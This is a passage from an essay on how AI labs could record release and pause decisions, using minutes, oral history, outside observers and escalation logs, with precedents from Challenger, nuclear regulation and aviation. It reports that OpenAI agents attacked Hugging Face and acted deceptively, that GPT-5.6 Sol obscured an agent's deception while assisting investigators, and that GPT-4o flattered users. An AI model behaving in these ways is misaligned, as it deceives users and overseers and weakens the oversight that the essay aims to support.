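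The public learned much more in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Murati had reportedly given Sutskever screenshots and other material about Altman, and Sutskever had taken his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo. The table lists what documents from the time support separately from what people said later.

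| Question | Sources from the time | Later sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided, and when? | The document the four directors signed on November 16 | None needed |
| What evidence did they have? | Sutskever's memo | Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own |
| Why did they do it? | The phrase about candour, and a statement that Sunday that his lack of transparency had undermined the board's supervision | Toner's and McCauley's testimony about dishonesty and resistance to oversight |
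| What else did they consider? | Nothing public from before the vote | No full account |
| Where did Murati stand? | Her text messages, and her signature at the top of the employees' letter | Her deposition, and Toner's criticism of her |

The sources from the time are most useful for showing what people did. In 78 text messages over 14 hours, Murati kept Altman informed about the board's position and wrote that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the board's latest move. Early the next morning she told a Microsoft executive that they were "close to having the board resign". Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive". Without these messages, a historian would have had to choose between Toner's account of that weekend and Murati's.

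The messages are less reliable about what the directors thought. Murati wrote that the board was convinced Altman had to go and had explained all its reasons to her. Altman asked why, in that case, the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back. Both were describing conversations with the same few directors, and both wanted Altman to return. Brief minutes from each board meeting that weekend could have shown whether the directors were wavering, divided or misunderstood. If the board kept any, they do not seem to be public.

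We know the directors' individual reasons mostly from testimony. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and described repeated crises caused by his behaviour, Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner gave the example of the board learning of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Emails and board papers from 2022 could show whether anybody had told the directors beforehand, but not how much this mattered to Toner when she voted to dismiss Altman a year later.

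Both women spoke after Altman had returned and they had lost their seats. Neisser's study of John Dean suggests that such witnesses may well be right about the general pattern and wrong about particular conversations. The four directors may also have disagreed about the reasons. According to one of Murati's messages, by Monday Sutskever had signed the employees' petition against the decision he had helped to make four days earlier. A document signed by all four directors can't show how sure each of them was.

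It is still unclear how much the decision was about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety. Murati testified that her own criticisms of Altman were "completely management related", and a list of complaints she wrote in September 2022 is mostly about shifting priorities and constant pressure. But Field reports that the alleged dishonesty included statements about OpenAI's safety processes.

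Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, their hired expert on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sound way to avoid outcome bias, but it assumes the claim is true. A decision record from the launch would show whether anyone asked about a review and what answer they got.

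### Minutes for a release or pause meeting

The minutes of a release meeting can be short if the secretary records the right things. This template continues the invented example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options, including any that somebody withdrew | Release on June 1; release to 50 partners first; wait two weeks for better filters |
| Evidence, by version, and who had read it | Safety report, version 7, read by all three; language test of May 20, read only by safeguards |
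| Earlier conversations about the decision | Product and security agreed by phone on May 27 to support June 1 |
| Vote, by name | Product and security for June 1; safeguards for waiting |
| Main reasons of the majority | No serious incident with the last model; security can close an account within an hour |
| Each dissent, in the dissenter's own words | "The filters missed 6 of 20 harmful requests in languages other than English. I would fix that first." |
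| Corrections, with name and date | Head of security, May 30: "Within an hour on weekdays. At night it can take six." |

The minutes of a meeting about whether to pause work need the same entries. The options listed should include continuing, and the minutes should specify what would have to happen before work resumes and who will decide whether it has happened.

The Fed is the reason for the entry on earlier conversations. If two of three members settle a matter by phone, the minutes of a short and friendly meeting will mislead anyone who doesn't know about the call. The secretary can ask about such calls at the start of the meeting and record the answer in one line.

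Dissenters should send their own text within a day, and neither the chair nor the lawyers should be able to edit it. A lawyer who wants a change can add a note underneath. In a summary, "I would fix that first" can easily become "a member raised a question about language coverage", which leaves out that the member wanted to delay the launch.

Corrections belong beside the original because people acted on what they heard in the room. The head of safeguards, for example, lowered a risk estimate because of the claim that security could close an account within an hour. If the secretary replaced that claim with the accurate one, a later reader would not understand why the estimate had fallen. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis corrected Meade's figures in a similar way, putting a note with the new percentages in front of the article and leaving the old ones in the text.

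Members should approve or correct the minutes within three days, before much is known about the outcome. The board can still adopt them formally at its next meeting, but any later change should appear as a dated correction.

### AI-written notes

AI meeting assistants can transcribe a discussion, label the speakers and draft a summary within minutes, which removes much of the work of keeping a detailed record. An assistant could also compare the secretary's draft with the transcript and list every objection the draft leaves out. This may be its most valuable use for a decision record.

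These tools can also introduce errors. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio segments they tested. Newer systems may do better, but one invented sentence could reverse someone's recorded position on a release. A summary can also omit a hesitant objection made during an hour of agreement, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate. Each speaker should therefore check what the notes attribute to them, and a human secretary should be responsible for the final text.

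An AI lab should not use a model to write the minutes of a meeting about whether to release or pause that model, even though the lab's own models are the obvious choice for taking minutes. Errors in the model's favour would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, and later readers would have reason to distrust even an accurate record. The lab can instead use a person or another developer's system, if its security rules allow this.

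If an assistant transcribes everything said in a meeting, the lab will have a full transcript even if it didn't mean to keep one. Staff who know this may become as careful about what they say as the Fed's members did after 1993. The lab should decide beforehand whether to keep the audio and transcript, tell everyone in the room, and check that the supplier treats its copies the same way.

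## Oral history and outside observers

People who guard their words in a recorded meeting may speak more freely to an interviewer the next day, particularly if the recording will stay closed for years. In oral history, a trained interviewer records a participant at length and deposits the recording in an archive, where later researchers can use it in ways the interviewer didn't anticipate. Journalists usually interview people for a single article, and their full recordings seldom reach an archive.

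### How an interview works

The interviewer starts by reading the emails, test reports and minutes, which makes it possible to ask about a particular meeting and notice when an answer conflicts with them. The historian of physics Lillian Hoddeson found that a well-chosen document can also help people get beyond a story they have told many times, as Leber (2025) explains in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German-language study of an oral history project at MIT.

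Interviewers should start with open questions, such as "What did you expect to happen?", so that the speaker decides what mattered. A question like "Were you worried about the language test?" suggests a worry the speaker may not have had. Interviewers should bring out the documents only after the speaker has given an unaided account, because otherwise nobody can tell what the speaker remembered from what they had just read.

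After an interview, the speaker reviews the transcript and may correct a name or delete the most revealing remark, so the archive should keep both the original and the reviewed version. For example, the University of Edinburgh's file *Transcripts of Noreen's interview with Charles Weiner* holds two transcripts of a 1977 interview with the molecular biologist Noreen Murray, one with her annotations.

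The speaker should also sign a form that sets out who may use the interview and when it opens to them. The University at Albany holds a donated collection in which some interviews have no such form, and it restricts those interviews until the speakers or their heirs give permission. The form must not promise that a closed interview will stay closed, because a court can order the archive to hand it over, as happened to Boston College.

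### Days or years afterwards

An interview within days of a decision can capture what people expected, what they feared and what they chose not to mention, before the outcome changes their memories. But the people interviewed still work for the company, and they don't yet know which details will matter. Ten years later they may have left, and may talk more freely about a former boss. They can also explain what the decision led to, but they are much less reliable on what they thought at the time.

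Between 1961 and 1964, Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, interviewed the founders of quantum physics about discoveries they had made decades earlier. Leber writes that the physicists were disappointing witnesses to their own past.

A lab should interview people both around the time of a decision and years later. If someone describes a launch as routine in June and reckless five years later, a historian with both recordings can ask what changed their mind.

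### The MIT interviews on recombinant DNA

The closest precedent for interviewing AI labs' staff comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to move genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could endanger public health. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, and in February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, decided to end it and draw up safety guidelines instead.

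Charles Weiner, a historian of science at MIT, became interested in the recombinant DNA debate in November 1974, when the biologist David Baltimore told colleagues there about the risks of the research and the coming Asilomar conference. The collection began with a tape of Baltimore's talk. Between 1975 and 1979, Weiner, the communication researcher Rae Goodell and their team interviewed 122 scientists, policymakers, activists and journalists, including 36 people who had been at Asilomar. They also taped meetings and hearings as these took place, and gathered about 5,000 documents.

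Most interviews began with the speaker's family and career, then turned to how they first came across the technique and how dangerous they thought it was. Weiner wanted to know in detail what people had understood, perceived and done, and said that the interviews "were not opinion polls".

The team paid particular attention to a dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, MIT's home city. Harvard planned a laboratory there for riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on June 23, 1976. The city imposed a six-month moratorium, set up a citizens' committee to study the risks, and in February 1977 passed a law that let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

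Two interviews from that spring contain reasons that would probably never have appeared in minutes. Vellucci told Goodell in May 1977 that he had warned of Frankenstein's monster at the hearing because the press "were never satisfied unless I gave them that touch of Frankenstein". City councillor Barbara Ackermann said that her doubts about the laboratory came partly from *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about deadly microbes from space that she had recently seen on television. Either of them might have remembered a more dignified reason if the interviews had taken place twenty years later.

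Weiner and his students also filmed the June hearing. When they compared the film with the city stenographers' transcript, they found the transcript "filled with inaccuracies".

More than 80 people had used the collection by 1979, and it became a main source for the standard histories of the controversy, including Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics*. MIT Libraries now offers some of the material online in its *oral history collection on the recombinant DNA controversy*, including records of the hearings and of the citizens' committee. Weiner and Goodell planned a book but never finished it, so depositing the material mattered more than publishing from it. The Bancroft Library in Berkeley, California, another centre of the biotechnology industry, had no coordinated programme to document that industry until after 1995. By then it had to rely on people's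 memories of the 1970s.

Leber also criticizes the MIT project's influence on later histories. Weiner wanted to show that science can't be separated from politics, and the Cambridge dispute illustrated this so well that it took up a large part of many interviews. Historians then relied on those interviews and made Cambridge the model of public participation in science. Goodell herself had pointed out in 1979 that the city had used citizens' committees before and that Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began. Krimsky had sat on the citizens' committee whose work he described.

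Vellucci and the newspapers had dramatised the affair from the start, so the collection probably wasn't the main cause of the legend. But historians write about events they have sources for. An archive with forty interviews about one spectacular AI launch and two about each ordinary one would distort later histories in the same way. The interviewer should therefore choose events by the lab's rule for opening decision records rather than by which make the best stories.

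### Participants and documents in one room

In the 1980s the psychologist James Blight and his colleague janet Lang developed critical oral history. The Balsillie School, a Canadian institute, describes it as combining the memories of former decision-makers, declassified documents from every country involved, and scholars' analysis. All three come together at a conference that lasts several days. According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, nobody reads from a script or prepared paper, and the scholars and documents are there to check and prompt the participants' memories.

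Blight and Lang first used the method on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy's former advisers met in Florida in 1987, and Soviet and Cuban officials joined later meetings.

At a conference in Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov mentioned in passing that his country's forces in Cuba had also been armed with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly. Kennedy's advisers had discussed an invasion without knowing about these weapons, which could have killed huge numbers of American troops and drawn a nuclear response. Blanton reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What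 It Used to Be* that some scholars did not believe Gribkov at first. Soviet documents later proved that the plans had included even more tactical weapons than he described.

The general supplied a fact the Americans had not known to look for, and the documents confirmed it. Six months after a release, a lab could hold a small version of such a conference, bringing together the people who made the decision, their private forms, the minutes and the machine logs. It should interview each person alone first, because former colleagues can talk one another into a shared story when they meet as a group.

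### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the tapes

The missile crisis also allows an unusually direct comparison between a participant's account and a recording. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote a memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that was published in 1969, the year after he was assassinated. In it he describes himself as steadily supporting the blockade against advisers who wanted to attack. The president secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can now check that account against the tapes.

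On October 16, the first day of the crisis, Robert Kennedy argued for invading Cuba. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2007) shows that he suggested the United States might as well "get it over with, and take our losses", and wondered aloud about finding a pretext. His memoir credits him with the idea of answering Khrushchev's first, milder letter and ignoring the second. On the tape of October 27, three other advisers recommend this before he says anything.

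An earlier biographer, Arthur Schlesinger, found a remark in Robert Kennedy's papers that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", and took it as evidence that Kennedy had wanted peace from the start. The quotation was accurate, but Sheldon Stern, the first outsider to hear the tapes, explains in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that Kennedy was arguing that bombing was too weak and only an invasion would do.

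A conference helped to expose another gap in the memoir. The president had ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. At the conference, held in Moscow in 1989, the former Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, challenged Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the book, about the deal. Sorensen admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to it. Blanton adds that in 1962 Robert Kennedy had handed back a Soviet letter that mentioned the deal, telling Dobrynin that its publication could ruin his own career. People may deliberately keep the most important part of a decision out of the file, so an interviewer has to ask about it.

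Even with the tapes, historians disagree about Robert Kennedy's position. Stern thinks he was a hawk throughout the crisis. White, who also uses written minutes, finds that he supported the blockade by October 18, argued passionately for it on the 19th and then wavered. White's reading seems fairer because it accounts for the October 19 speech, but neither reading matches the memoir.

### What exists for AI

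The best-known collection of interviews with AI researchers and executives is *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech. It draws on more than a hundred recorded conversations from mid-2020 onwards, with guests including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. *Between Hype and History*, a favourable review in American Affairs, says Patel cares less about his guests' lives and accomplishments than about their ideas and where they think the technology is heading.

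It is therefore mainly a record of opinions. The chapters cover subjects such as safety and the pace of progress, and each combines about a dozen interview excerpts. The last chapter collects the guests' predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which range from 2025 to 2040. These forecasts are valuable because the guests made them in public before anyone knew the answer. A researcher would still do better to use the original episodes, which are dated and keep each answer with its question.

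The book has much less on why a lab released a particular model. According to the review, Patel has won his guests' trust partly by rarely raising controversial issues. Disputed decisions are controversial issues. The guests also knew that their employers, competitors and customers could listen. Some well-known critics, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, do not appear in the book.

University archives still interview people about disputed technologies. North Carolina State University Libraries' *Archiving Agricultural Genetic Engineering and Society (AAGES) Oral Histories* (2019) contains interviews from 2012 to 2018 about genetically engineered crops. It is unclear whether any archive is now interviewing the staff of frontier AI labs, and a project that had promised its speakers secrecy would have little reason to publicize its work.

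### Observers who are present

An observer who is already there when something happens depends less on anyone's memory. The sociologist Harry Collins began studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, in the early 1970s. When their instruments picked up the first signal in September 2015, he was reading their internal emails and could follow day by day how they became convinced it was real. He kept the detection secret until they announced it in February 2016, and published his account, *Gravity's Kiss*, in 2017.

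AI labs are unlikely to wait forty years for an observer to earn their trust. OpenAI tried a faster approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the method. The three investigators first arrived on July 29, about two weeks after the attack, and spent six days on site over three visits. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

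The return visits made a large difference. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts from a search for signs of the break-in. After they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An observer who gets only one visit and one batch of files may not find out what is missing.

The investigators could not read that much text, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Human historians can also grow too sympathetic to the people they study, but they usually were not involved in the events themselves. METR disclosed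 the model's role and these problems with its work.

The bigger limitation for studying decisions is that the seven agreed questions were about the models and the test, not OpenAI's managers. On July 5, OpenAI began a security investigation after its agents' activity caused an outage, and it paused a number of evaluations. It approved a restart on July 7, and the attack came from the runs that followed. METR gives the date of the approval, but not who approved the restart or how risky they thought it was.

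Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators typically do. By December 15, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support this work, which would also address who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence. The table compares the three arrangements.

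| Observer | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | Decades of contact, including internal emails | Worked for a university | His own books; he kept the discovery secret until the physicists announced it |
| METR at OpenAI | Six days, nine researchers, about 1,300 transcripts; could not run the main model involved | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000; scope agreed with OpenAI | Free to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could remove anything else that was not public |
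| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | "Deeper" than usual, with no published list | Promised, with no published terms | No published terms |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for more access, so that outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that air-crash investigators have.

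METR's report begins with a useful protection, a statement of whether OpenAI removed anything important without acknowledgement in the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. But METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment calls in drafting and redaction. An observer who needs to be invited back will always feel some of this pressure. Fixed terms that guarantee access for several years would reduce it.

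Anthropic has already shown outsiders some internal criticism. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic Risk Report, the reviewers had a draft of the company's internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. To study a release decision, an embedded evaluator would also need to attend the meeting, or at least see its minutes and interview the attendees.

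### An interview plan for one release

Suppose the invented release meeting took place on Thursday, May 28, with the launch due on Monday, June 1, and the three deciders filled in their private forms beforehand. An outside interviewer with two colleagues could then follow this timetable.

| When | Who | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Friday morning, May 29 | The engineer who ran the language test; the manager who deals with partners | What they knew, and whom they had told |
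| Friday, 2 p.m., in three separate rooms | The heads of product, security and safeguards | What they expect to happen, why they voted as they did, and what they left unsaid |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The secretary | How the discussion went; the draft minutes go out afterwards |
| Early September | The same six people, separately | What they now remember and think, first without their forms and then with them |
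| About five years later | The same people, including any who have left | What they could not say at the time, and what the decision led to |

Interviewers speak to the engineer and the manager first because those two know the evidence and would find it harder to contradict a boss whose account had already spread through the office. Their answers also give the interviewers specific questions for the three deciders. Separate interviewers then speak to the deciders at the same time, so that none of them can brief the next. If only one interviewer is available, the head of safeguards, who dissented, should go first of the three, since the majority's account is likely to spread faster.

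Prompt interviews matter because witnesses pick up details from one another without noticing. In an experiment that Fiona Gabbert and colleagues published in 2003, 71% of witnesses who had discussed an event with a partner later reported details they could only have got from the partner. The lab should therefore ask participants not to discuss the meeting until Friday evening, and hold back the draft minutes until then. Interviewers should never tell one person what another has said.

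Some contact is unavoidable, so interviewers should always ask, "Whom have you talked to about this since the meeting, and what have you read?" A historian who later finds the same striking phrase in two transcripts can judge whether two people noticed the same thing or one repeated the other.

The September round of interviews falls just after the 90-day forecasts come due. The interviewer asks each decider what probability of serious misuse they gave in May before showing them the form. If the head of product remembers 15% but the form has 5%, the interviewer can ask about the difference during the interview.

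The first round would take about five hours of staff time if each interview lasts 50 minutes. The interviewers should send the recordings to the outside archive the same evening and leave no copy with the lab, so that managers can't find out what their subordinates said.

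## Recording a safety concern as it is raised

In the invented release, the engineer who ran the language test saw the filters fail on May 20, eight days before the three deciders met. No meeting was scheduled that afternoon, and no rule required the engineer to write anything down. If the head of safeguards had been on holiday, the result might never have reached the release meeting, and there would have been no trace of it in the minutes.

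A safety concern can start with anyone at any hour, whereas a release decision has a date, an agenda and senior people whose job is to decide. The first person to notice a problem may be a new employee who doubts their own judgment. When a concern goes unanswered, often nobody decided to ignore it, and a manager meant to reply but forgot.

Most concerns also turn out to be false alarms, so researchers who study only the famous ones will draw the wrong lessons. Suppose a lab's staff raise 200 concerns in a year, of which 10 turn out to be serious. In 80 of the 200, the person could say only that something felt wrong, and 8 of those 80 were serious. An investigator who looked only at the 10 serious cases would find that 80% began with a vague warning, and might conclude that the lab should stop work whenever somebody has a bad feeling. The full list shows that 90% of the vague warnings were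 false alarms. Vague warnings were still right 10% of the time, compared with 5% for all concerns, which is a reason to run another test but not to cancel a launch. Researchers can calculate these rates only if the lab has kept records of the concerns it dismissed.

### The log, entry by entry

An escalation log is a running list of concerns, with a few dated lines for each. The person who noticed the problem, or whoever they told, writes the first lines the same day. Letting the person who was told write them matters because a junior engineer who has just said something awkward to a manager may not want to file paperwork about it as well. The language test would look like this in the log.

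| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who saw what, and when | The engineer who ran the test, May 20, 4:10 p.m.: filters missed 6 of 20 harmful requests in languages other than English |
| How sure they were | 95% that the filters miss more than 1 in 20 such requests; 40% that real users would get through as easily, because the engineer wrote all 20 requests |
| Whom they told | Head of safeguards, by message, May 20, 5:30 p.m. |
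| The reply | May 21, 11 a.m.: "Worrying, but it's a small test. I'll raise it on the 28th." |
| Time taken | 17.5 hours to a reply, 8 days to a decision |
| Reason for closing | May 28: the committee accepted the risk by two votes to one. Nobody repeated the test |
| What would reopen it | A larger test in which the filters miss more than 1 in 20 |

The engineer gives separate probabilities for what they saw and for whether it matters, because a person can be sure of the first and unsure of the second. A single "fairly confident" would combine the two, and a later reader would not know which one the head of safeguards had doubted.

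The reason for closing a concern needs the most care. "Resolved" can mean that someone disproved the concern, fixed the problem, accepted the risk or ran out of time, so the form should make whoever closes the concern choose one of these. Disproved concerns and fixed problems are easy to confuse. If a team fixes a problem and no incident follows, the concern will look like a false alarm to anyone who counts incidents, even though raising it may have prevented one.

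As with minutes, staff should correct the log only by adding dated lines. The manager whose plan the concern threatens shouldn't close it. A concern that gets no reply within two working days should go automatically to the next person up.

### What a dated warning can establish

On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering about hot gas eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. He warned that if a recent failure in one kind of joint happened in another, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that people could die. He asked for a full team to work on the problem. On January 28, 1986, a booster joint failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

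With the memo, the presidential commission that investigated the accident could establish, without relying on anybody's memory, when Thiokol's management was warned (almost six months before the launch), how sure Boisjoly was (roughly even odds if that failure occurred), and what he wanted done. In October another Thiokol engineer, Bob Ebeling, began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!", which dates the complaint that the team was not getting what it needed.

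But Boisjoly's memo doesn't mention cold weather, which became the central issue on the night before the launch. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching below 53°F. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers left the call to confer among themselves, and the company came back with a signed recommendation to launch. The engineers' charts and the signed recommendation survive, but nobody recorded the call, so the commission had to piece together who had said what from testimony. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval testified that they had not known of the engineers' objection. A log in which each person recorded whom they had told would have shown how far the objection was passed on.

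The famous memos can also mislead people who read them after the Challenger accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records of earlier flights and found that the engineers themselves had repeatedly accepted O-ring damage as a tolerable risk. Their memos now look like a clear signal that management ignored, but people at the time read them alongside many other reports of problems with a shuttle that kept returning safely. Vaughan could make this argument only because NASA had kept the paperwork from successful flights.

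### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has had a formal process for dissenting staff since around 1980. An employee who disagrees with an agency position on a matter of professional judgment can file a differing professional opinion. They describe in writing the agency's position, how their own differs, and what they think will happen if the agency doesn't change course. A senior manager appoints a three-person panel, choosing one member from names the employee suggests. The panel interviews the employee, agrees with them on a summary of the issues, investigates and reports. The manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The agency has aimed to reach the first decision in about four months. It can publish the case file if the employee agrees, including in cases the employee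 lost.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a formal dissent with the agency about newly studied earthquake faults near the plant. Peck argued that the faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until the owner had shown otherwise. The agency's review panel disagreed, and Peck lost the appeal in September 2014, more than a year after filing. The file is public, so anyone can read Peck's argument and the reasons for rejecting it. If an earthquake ever damages the plant, investigators can see how officials responded to the warning at the time, without relying on their memories.

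Other cases have taken much longer, and a lab would have replaced its model many times in the same period. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, questioned its approach to cracked tubes in steam generators. Ten years later an independent advisory committee found that some of his concerns had merit, though it did not reject the agency's approach as a whole.

Staff at the agency, which has roughly 3,000 people, file only a handful of opinions through the process in most years, and one reason may be fear. In a study that agency staff completed in 2018, some people who had used its dissent channels believed they had missed out on good appraisals, assignments or promotions as a result. Their belief doesn't prove that managers punished them, but it would be enough to deter their colleagues. The process is therefore a better model for recording a concern that someone is already prepared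 to fight for than for recording an engineer's doubtful result on 20 test requests.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

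The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, even though it promised them some immunity. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System has run on these lines since:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report, with their name on a separate strip.
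2. Analysts read it, and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, so the reporter holds the only proof of having filed.
4. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and puts selected reports in a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, it alerts the people who can fix it.

If the FAA later finds that a reporter who has the strip broke a rule, it will usually waive the penalty, provided that the breach was inadvertent, they filed the report within ten days, and they have no recent violations. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

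People have sent NASA more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in busy recent years. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have a reason to report whatever might get them fined. Collecting reports is also easier than learning from them. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general examined a related programme, in which airline employees report through their employers, and found that the FAA had no adequate way to compile and analyse the results nationally.

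### Would a log silence people?

Staff may stop mentioning half-formed worries if they know that every worry will be permanently recorded, and those are the most important concerns to log. The Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests that people do speak more carefully on the record.

The aviation system is the best evidence on the other side. Pilots file about 100,000 dated, written reports of their own mistakes each year. The main change between 1975 and 1976 was who received the reports, which suggests that people worry more about who will read a report than about putting it in writing. The nuclear process also suggests this, since few people use it and their managers know who they are. But the two systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Pilots may receive a waiver in return for reporting, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. Also, nobody has counted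 the informal warnings that pilots or nuclear engineers decided not to give because a formal channel existed.

A lab can't copy the aviation system exactly, because in a team of six everyone will know who ran the language test. But it can let staff take a concern to someone outside their chain of command, who records it without the name. NASA returns the name to the reporter, but a historian may want to interview that person in five years, so an outside archive could keep the name under seal, though a court might order its release. The lab shouldn't record ordinary conversation, such as a remark over lunch, until the speaker or a listener thinks it could change a decision.

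### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, dates events unusually well. The company began rolling out the new version of its model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

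The account of what happened before the launch is much vaguer. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Experts who had spent time with the model did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and wrote a week later that this had been "the wrong call".

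An escalation log would have preserved:

- how many experts had felt that something was off, out of how many, and on which dates
- what each of them wrote, with the conversations that prompted it
- how likely they thought it was that users would be harmed or would complain, and whether any of them wanted to delay
- whether the people who decided had read those remarks or only a summary
- who closed the concern, and whether they gave a reason at the time other than the good test results
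- how often experts had made similar remarks about earlier updates

The conversations would be most useful for showing what the experts had noticed. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so a complaint about tone might have been about flattery or about something unrelated, such as too many exclamation marks. OpenAI wrote afterwards, when its staff already knew what the problem was, that the experts' assessments "were hinting at something important".

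The last item helps us judge whether the decision was a bad one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If some expert had found each update slightly off but users had been happy with it, it was reasonable to trust the measurements again. Ignoring the warning was much harder to defend if it was the first of its kind.

OpenAI promised that from then on it would block launches over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was qualitative. Recording that evidence is now more important, because a tester's impression can stop a launch and the company will want to know whose impressions have been right before.

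### Reports of broken rules at Anthropic

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic already commits to documenting one kind of concern, reports of possible breaches of the policy itself. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. For a complaint about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company also commits to investigating each report promptly, documenting the findings, and protecting the person who made it from retaliation.

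Anthropic updates the board every quarter on these reports, "whether substantiated or not", so it must tell the board about dismissed complaints too. A researcher with access to several years of updates could compare the dismissed complaints with the upheld ones. If Anthropic upholds a complaint that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The rule covers only breaches of the policy, and many safety concerns don't involve a breach. An engineer who thinks that a model behaves strangely, or that a permitted test is too easy, has nothing to report under the rule. The GPT-4o testers wouldn't have had anything to report either. Anthropic also doesn't commit to recording how sure the reporter was or how long each step took. Anthropic could extend the process to any safety concern by changing a few words, though the board would probably then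 need a summary instead of a list.

### The Medicare breach

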